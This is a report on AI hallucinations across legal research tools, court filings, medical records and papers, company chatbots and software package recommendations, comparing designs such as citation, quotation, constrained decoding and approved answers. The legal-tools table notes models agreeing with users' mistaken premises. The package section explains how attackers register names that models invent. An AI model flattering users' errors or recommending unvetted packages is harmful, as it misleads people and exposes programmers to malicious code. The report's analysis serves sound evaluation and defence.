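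### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal tools that use RAG. They registered their 202 questions in advance so they couldn't choose them after seeing the answers. They tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research in late May. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

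| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that a small, carefully edited collection doesn't guarantee reliable answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, much as the Japanese chatbots searched only the cancer service. It declined or left incomplete most of the questions, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. The questions may explain the difference. One page can often explain what a cancer treatment involves, but a legal answer may depend on several cases and on which court decided them.

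The journal version of the study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), traces the causes of hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents the tool retrieved. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause, as a share of the tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The authority didn't apply (wrong court or overruled, for example) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
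| The model reasoned badly from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives how often each cause contributed to a hallucination across all questions. Poor search did so on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while bad reasoning did so on about 5% and 20% respectively. So Westlaw's higher rate seems to come mostly from bad reasoning. In one answer, its tool said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, when the cited passage described what the defendant had announced. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Identifying these causes was partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages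 the model received.

Both companies objected to the first version of the study, which didn't include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for such questions and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times without success. When they later tested it, it gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI and twice as many hallucinated ones. A LexisNexis executive told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate.

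A fairer objection is that the questions were harder than everyday legal research. Seventy of them concerned law that varies by place or has changed over time, and 22 contained a false premise. But the false premises don't explain the result, since accuracy was highest on the questions that contained them.

### What later tests of legal tools add

The 2024 figures may no longer apply to these products. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, advises lawyers to read the study cautiously because it seems to cover older versions.

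In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions to three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on the questions they answered, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. Access to a legal database therefore improved the citations more than the answers. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, below all four products.

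These scores look much better than those from 2024, but the two sets can't be compared directly. The questions were different, and neither Lexis nor Westlaw appears in these results. An answer could also lose accuracy points for leaving something out, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contained a hallucination. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. The published scores could therefore overstate how well the industry as a whole performs.

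*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Experienced defenders at a public defenders' office gave NotebookLM, Google's RAG tool, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. Problems appeared in 66% of the answers, including invented or incorrect references, missed legal nuance and incomplete answers. That figure includes incomplete answers that may contain nothing false, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The result does suggest that giving the tool relevant documents isn't enough to prevent these problems.

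### A citation for every claim

A system can cite sources by choosing passages first and writing sentences from them, or by writing the answer first and then looking for sources that support it. Either way, readers can see which claims lack a citation and check the rest. The remaining risk is that a real source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Even with web search, GPT-5.2 made this error in 46% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions.

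Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems on 480 questions, from ordinary web searches to requests for medical advice. At one end of the spectrum, a system returned only passages from sources. Others joined, paraphrased or condensed quotations, or added new claims. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers for usefulness and checked whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

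One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The answer made of quotations identified one director as Argentine and the other as British, but did not state that their countries were different. The condensed answer began with "No" and then named the two directors. The conclusion follows from the quotations, but no source contained it, so a system limited to quotation could not give it.

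The order of writing and citing seemed to matter a great deal. When the system chose its quotations first, 95% to 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence, even in the freer writing styles. A system that let GPT-4 write first and then searched for sources fully supported only 43% of its sentences. For Google's Gemini, tested in August and September 2024, the figure was 15%. A sentence without full support may still be true, so these figures don't show how often the systems were wrong. The systems also differed in ways other than this order.

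Annotators found freer answers more useful but slower to check. Just paraphrasing the quotations increased checking time by over 40%, and sentences from the system that wrote first took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. The size of the gain in usefulness is less clear, because the paper's figure of more than 200% is impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 3 unless the researchers rescaled the scores. Annotators rated how useful an answer seemed, and they often lacked the knowledge to judge whether it was correct.

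The way a system displays citations can hide the claims that most need checking. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as bad law. The false claim stayed in the answer, but readers had no link through which they could have found that the case was overruled.

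*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A developer could add a program that checks each citation and deletes unsupported sentences, but like any detector, it will miss some errors and delete some sound sentences.

### Quotations joined by generated text

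It is much easier to enforce exact quotation than to ensure that a source supports a claim. A program compares each quotation with the source character by character and rejects any that differ. In Worledge and colleagues' quotation system, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks, and the model wrote the rest to connect the quotations.

Those joining words can still be false. In the passage about *Second Life*, Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise players' rights. If a model quoted the announcement word for word but introduced it with "The court held that", the program would accept the sentence.

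The stricter version leaves out the joining words. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) present a system that answers questions about more than 100,000 papers on language technology using only passages copied from them. They call it hallucination-free, which is right in the narrow sense that it can only produce sentences that appear in the papers.

The experiment tested whether models chose the right text. It used 20 questions, each with the five passages the search ranked highest. Members of the research team marked the useful words in these 100 passages and found none in 53 of them.

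| Model | Selected words that were useful (precision) | Useful words that it selected (recall) | Passages from which it selected nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's small trained model | 65% | 45% | 60 |
| Mistral Small, asked for longer extracts | 34% | 73% | 35 |

The trained model missed more than half of the useful words and skipped at least seven passages that contained some. Mistral found more of the useful text but quoted from at least 18 passages that had none. A system can therefore quote with perfect accuracy and still give a poor answer. The test is small, the team marked the text themselves, and they couldn't properly measure how much the annotators agreed. They also didn't grade complete answers, so the results don't show how often a reader would form a false belief.

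Quotation doesn't make up for a failed search either. In one case, a program had generated the question from Mark Perlin's 1991 paper on parsing. The five passages all came from four other papers on similar subjects, two of which the annotators judged relevant.

### How copied sentences can mislead

Even well-chosen sentences can mislead without the text around them. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied summaries made only of text copied from CNN and Daily Mail articles. People examined 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

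| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% |
| A connection between sentences or fragments is false | 1.1% |
| A connection is incomplete, as when a summary opens with "But" | 10.7% |
| The selection is misleading in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that climbers leave rubbish on Mount Everest, and that an Indian army team was therefore going to collect it. It also mentioned that most people who try to reach the summit fail. One summary kept the sentence about failing but dropped the one about rubbish. The sentence about the army came next and began with "That's why", so the army seemed to be collecting rubbish because climbers don't reach the top. Another system copied fragments of sentences, and its summary could be read to mean that more than 200 climbers had died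 cleaning up.

Only the first and third problems introduce claims the article doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries, so the 30.3% isn't a rate of false statements. Most of the other problems leave the reader confused or guessing. The systems also predate current language models, which might choose sentences more sensibly.

The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest problems. Neighbouring sentences keep their context, so one remedy is to quote longer, unbroken passages, though the reader then has to read more text, some of it irrelevant. Automatic checking is a weaker remedy, because four of the five existing measures that Zhang and colleagues tried had little or no correlation with people's judgements.

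### Names and codes from an approved list

Sometimes only one part of an answer has to be exact, such as the name of a river, a drug or a court case. Constrained decoding restricts that part to a list. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that can't continue a listed name to zero and rescales the rest. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, and $a(v)$ is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for others, the new probability is

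$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,a(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,a(u)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing a river for Braunschweig, each name is a single token, and the list contains every river in Germany.

| Name | Probability without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ocker (not a river) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Oder | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Oker (correct) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Oste | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The list removes the misspelling and makes the correct answer more probable. But if the program always takes the most probable name, the visitor now reads "Oder" instead of "Ocker". That is arguably worse, because a visitor with a map could guess that "Ocker" meant the Oker. Fingscheidt and colleagues got three wrong names from their model, and the list would have excluded only "Ocker".

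Names that span several tokens create another risk. A model might start writing an invented case with "Luther v.", and the program would force it to finish with a case that exists, such as *Luther v. Locke*. The citation would then pass any check that the case is real. The list should also include an option such as "none of these", or the model will have to choose an entry even when none fits.

The method guarantees that every name is valid, so that needs no experiment. How often a valid name is the wrong one depends on the model and the questions, so it has to be measured for each use. Lexis+ AI gives a rough idea of how much valid and correct can differ. LexisNexis claimed that the tool's linked citations were hallucination-free, meaning that they led to real documents, yet 17% of its answers in the 2024 test contained a hallucination.

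*CoCoLex* (2025) proposes a looser method for generating legal text. It favours copying words from the retrieved documents, guided by the model's confidence, but doesn't require it. The model can still write ordinary sentences, but it could also invent a name.

### A model that picks the answer

Constrained decoding can also limit a model to choosing an approved answer by number. The pharmacy could put a caller's question and 20 numbered entries into the prompt, and let the model output only a number or "none". The caller would receive the entry exactly as the pharmacist wrote it. Unlike vector matching, this method processes the question and the entry together, so the model might reject an entry about paracetamol when the question is about ibuprofen.

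The caller can still get the wrong entry. If the pharmacy has 1,000 entries, a search will probably have to choose the 20 that the model picks from, and the model can't pick one that the search left out. Returning two entries brings back the problem with copied sentences. "Ibuprofen is available without a prescription" and "Adults can take up to eight tablets in 24 hours" may both be correct entries, but if the second is about paracetamol, together they suggest a dangerous dose of ibuprofen.

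Approved replies can also fill the gaps in a system that otherwise generates text. Nishisako and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding standard replies that warn about a subject or explain why there is no good evidence on it. A patient who asks about mushrooms would then get a reviewed warning instead of a refusal.

### Comparing the five designs

| Design | Source of the words | Possible errors | Coverage | Cost of upkeep |
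|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text from documents | The model | Missing or wrong document, misreading, additions | Whatever the documents discuss, and more if the model falls back on its weights | Keeping the documents current |
| A citation for each claim | The model | The same, but easier to check if the citation is specific | The same, or less if a program deletes unsupported claims | The documents, plus links and any checking program |
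| Joined quotations | The documents, with short links by the model | Wrong passage, lost context, misleading links | Questions that existing sentences answer | Keeping the documents current |
| Names from a list | The list for the name, the model for the rest | The wrong valid name, and any error in the surrounding text | Names on the list | Adding and removing names |
| Approved answers chosen by a model | The people who wrote the entries | Wrong, outdated or misleading entry | Questions that someone anticipated | Writing and reviewing every entry |

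The evidence is strongest for two trade-offs. The cancer experiment measured how many questions a chatbot left unanswered in exchange for fewer hallucinations, and Worledge and colleagues measured how answers became more useful but harder to check as the model wrote more freely. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of either effect may have changed. Recski and colleagues found a trade-off between missing useful text and quoting irrelevant text, but only within one design.

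The case for lists of names, and for approved answers chosen by a language model, rests mainly on reasoning about how the methods work. Claims about upkeep also rest on reasoning rather than measurement. Reviewing 1,000 medical answers obviously seems to take longer than updating a list of rivers, but an operator choosing between RAG and approved answers would need to know how many hours each takes to maintain.

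A fair comparison would use the same questions and sources for all five designs. The cancer service would be a good place to try it. Its staff could write approved answers from the existing pages without seeing the test questions, record how long that took, and then have physicians grade every design's answers. The test questions should be a representative sample of those patients ask, because an even split between covered and uncovered subjects can't show how much coverage a design loses in practice.

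## Hallucinations observed in courts, hospitals and software

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the questions and graded the answers. When people use a language model at work, nobody grades most of what it writes, and a false answer usually goes unnoticed unless someone else checks it. Courts are a good place to observe false answers, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check citations and judges publish what they find.

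### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI.

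The total differs from the number of false citations or punishments, because one decision can concern ten invented cases and many end with a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the October version. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction, and in 466 the tool was only implied or unidentified. When courts named a tool, it was most often ChatGPT, which may only reflect how many people use it.

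Two lawyers asked the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, to review the rejection of their clients' asylum claims. Their opening brief contained several fabricated citations and quotations, the judges wrote in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, unlicensed law graduates at the firm had written the legal arguments, and the lawyers hadn't checked the citations. The lawyers called the errors typographical. One told the court three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible that it had been.

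In June 2026 the court fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required the firm to certify its use of AI in filings for two years. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The clients weren't harmed, since the court had granted their petition seven months earlier.

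### Are the numbers rising or falling?

The database grew quickly at first, from 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*) to 712 by the end of December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). But the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter up to 23 November. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible for the decline.

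The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some cases are added to the database late. The database grew by about 1,620 cases between the end of December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so are presumably cases from before 2026 that Charlotin learned about later. If so, the counts for recent quarters will rise too, and there has been more time to add late cases to the first quarter's count than to the others.

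Errors may also have become harder to catch. Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin had listed by late May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case, 6 involved only false quotations or misrepresented law, and 2 had entries that didn't specify the error. By contrast, when Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with web search on research questions, most errors involved real sources. This comparison is rough because lawyers use other tools for other tasks. But courts probably catch mostly invented cases because these are easier to expose than misdescribed real ones. If a model stopped inventing cases but still misdescribed real ones, Charlotin's count would fall by a larger share than the errors themselves.

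Neither the rise nor the fall gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik. The number caught can rise because more people use AI, more opponents check citations, or more volunteers report decisions to the database. The count also depends on which cases a tracker includes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones. Charlotin had 59 in June, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

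### Medical papers and patient records

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four major databases. It found 4,046 fabricated references, about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers, about one in 880.

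The rate of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so few of those published in 2023 would contain AI-generated text. The 2023 rate, which is only 7% of the latest one, is therefore a rough estimate of how many fabricated references have causes other than AI. However, Topaz and his team don't rule out that paper mills, which sell fake research, or changes in how databases index papers contributed to the rise. Their method also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the sentence citing it.

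UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a re-test of 20 models in which the newest ones almost never cited sources that don't exist. The re-test wasn't peer reviewed. Even if its result is right, the number of fabricated references could keep rising for a while. Many people still use older models, and if the error rate halves while use quadruples, the number of errors doubles.

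A language model built into patient records can affect treatment directly, whereas a false reference can harm patients only indirectly, for instance through a treatment guideline that relies on it. Sixteen primary-care clinics in Kenya used such a model to advise clinicians, and a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of their records from July to September 2024. It found hallucinations in 50 encounters (3.4%), mostly wrongly expanded acronyms and mistaken drug names.

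The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), so more than half of these, at least 65, contained no hallucination. The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 encounters, and therefore in most of the harmful ones. Presumably some advice was right in general but wrong for the patient, just as the pharmacy's paracetamol entry was wrong for a caller taking a cold remedy.

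The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which suggests they often didn't act on the advice. Ignoring the advice would protect patients from a hallucinated drug name but would also waste the good advice, which was much more common. The figures don't show whether the clinicians were more likely to ignore bad advice than good.

Models can also leave out something important. In an experiment on writing clinical notes, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences produced under 18 set-ups and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A doctor who reads the note may notice a false sentence, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the note leaves out an allergy.

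The note-writing rate is per sentence and Kenya's 3.4% is per encounter, so they can't be compared directly. If hallucinations were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. But after the researchers refined their prompts and procedure, major errors fell below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers.

### False answers from companies

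Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow this. He didn't open the link, according to the law firm Lerners, but few passengers would expect one part of an airline's website to contradict another.

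In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation by its chatbot*. The tribunal disagreed. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*.

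The Air Canada chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal defined it only as an "automated system" that gives information to visitors, as Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada* notes. Moffatt used it in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies still relied on scripted replies. An employee could have written the false sentence, which would make the error a bad entry in a fixed answer set. Switching to approved answers therefore probably wouldn't free a company from liability for such mistakes.

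Google has faced a similar claim over text that was clearly AI-generated. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, wrongly said that the publisher ran subscription scams and operated under shifting names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Later overviews included a note not to confuse the publisher with another name, which they described as dubious, so the error may have come from a mix-up between the two.

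On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable because it considered an overview to be Google's own content and not merely a search result. Its interim injunction forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal.

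Google also argued that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But readers have to suspect an error before they check, and the publisher may not know what they have seen. The court replied that Google could itself compare an overview with its sources and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. This argument is strongest after a complaint and weaker for the many overviews nobody has questioned, because Google would have to rely on an imperfect detector to find the false ones.

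### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues were the first to measure this on a large scale, using 16 models. They found that 19.7% of the recommended packages were hallucinated, with 205,474 different invented names, according to *PackMonitor* (2026).

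These invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register them. If an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, a programmer who follows a model's suggestion may install it. An older attack relied on programmers mistyping the name of a real package, but this one can work even when the programmer types the suggested name correctly.

While nobody has registered the invented package name, the mistake is easy to notice because the installation fails. Once an attacker registers a malicious package under that name, the installation succeeds and the programmer loses that warning. A program that only checks whether a package exists would also approve the malicious one. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) therefore recommends checking the registry for suspicious packages as well as missing names. Restricting a model to a list of package names would help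 only if someone had vetted the list.

*Importing Phantoms* measured invented packages in Python, JavaScript and Rust. It warns that the risk may be greater with smaller models, which programmers can run on their own machines to keep their code private. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran the 2024 prompts on newer models and reached the conclusion in its title. These tests measure attackers' opportunities, not how many programmers have installed malicious code because of an invented name.

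### Why people miss the errors

False citations are hard to spot because they look like real ones. Charlotin told AFP, in an interview published by The Straits Times, that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily imitate them, and that no lawyer knows every past case. The fabricated medical references often named real researchers, fitted the paper's topic and had plausible dates. Topaz began his audit after an AI app inserted a fake reference into one of his own papers. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years, so expertise in AI evidently isn't enough to catch every fake reference.

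Checking also takes time and sometimes money. The students who checked claims for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes per claim. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a South Carolina lawyer with forty years' experience who was rushing to write a motion over a weekend and included cases from Microsoft's Copilot without checking that they existed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case of this kind, the lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions.

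Some people do check a model's output, but they use the same model that produced the error. When the judge and the opposing side questioned the cases in *Mata*, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In a similar but milder case in Louisiana in 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

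Better models could make people less careful. "AI is just too good — but not perfect," Charlotin says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). If one citation in five is false and each takes five minutes to check, a lawyer finds an error about every 25 minutes. If one in 200 is false, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average. After a few hours without finding any, checking may well seem pointless, even though a single missed error can still lead to a sanction.

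These explanations come mostly from people who were caught, and many gave them to a judge who was deciding on a penalty. Haste and misplaced trust sound better than indifference, so the lawyers had a reason to emphasise them. People who caught a false citation before filing don't appear in the database. To measure how often people notice such errors, researchers would have to give them documents with a known number of errors.
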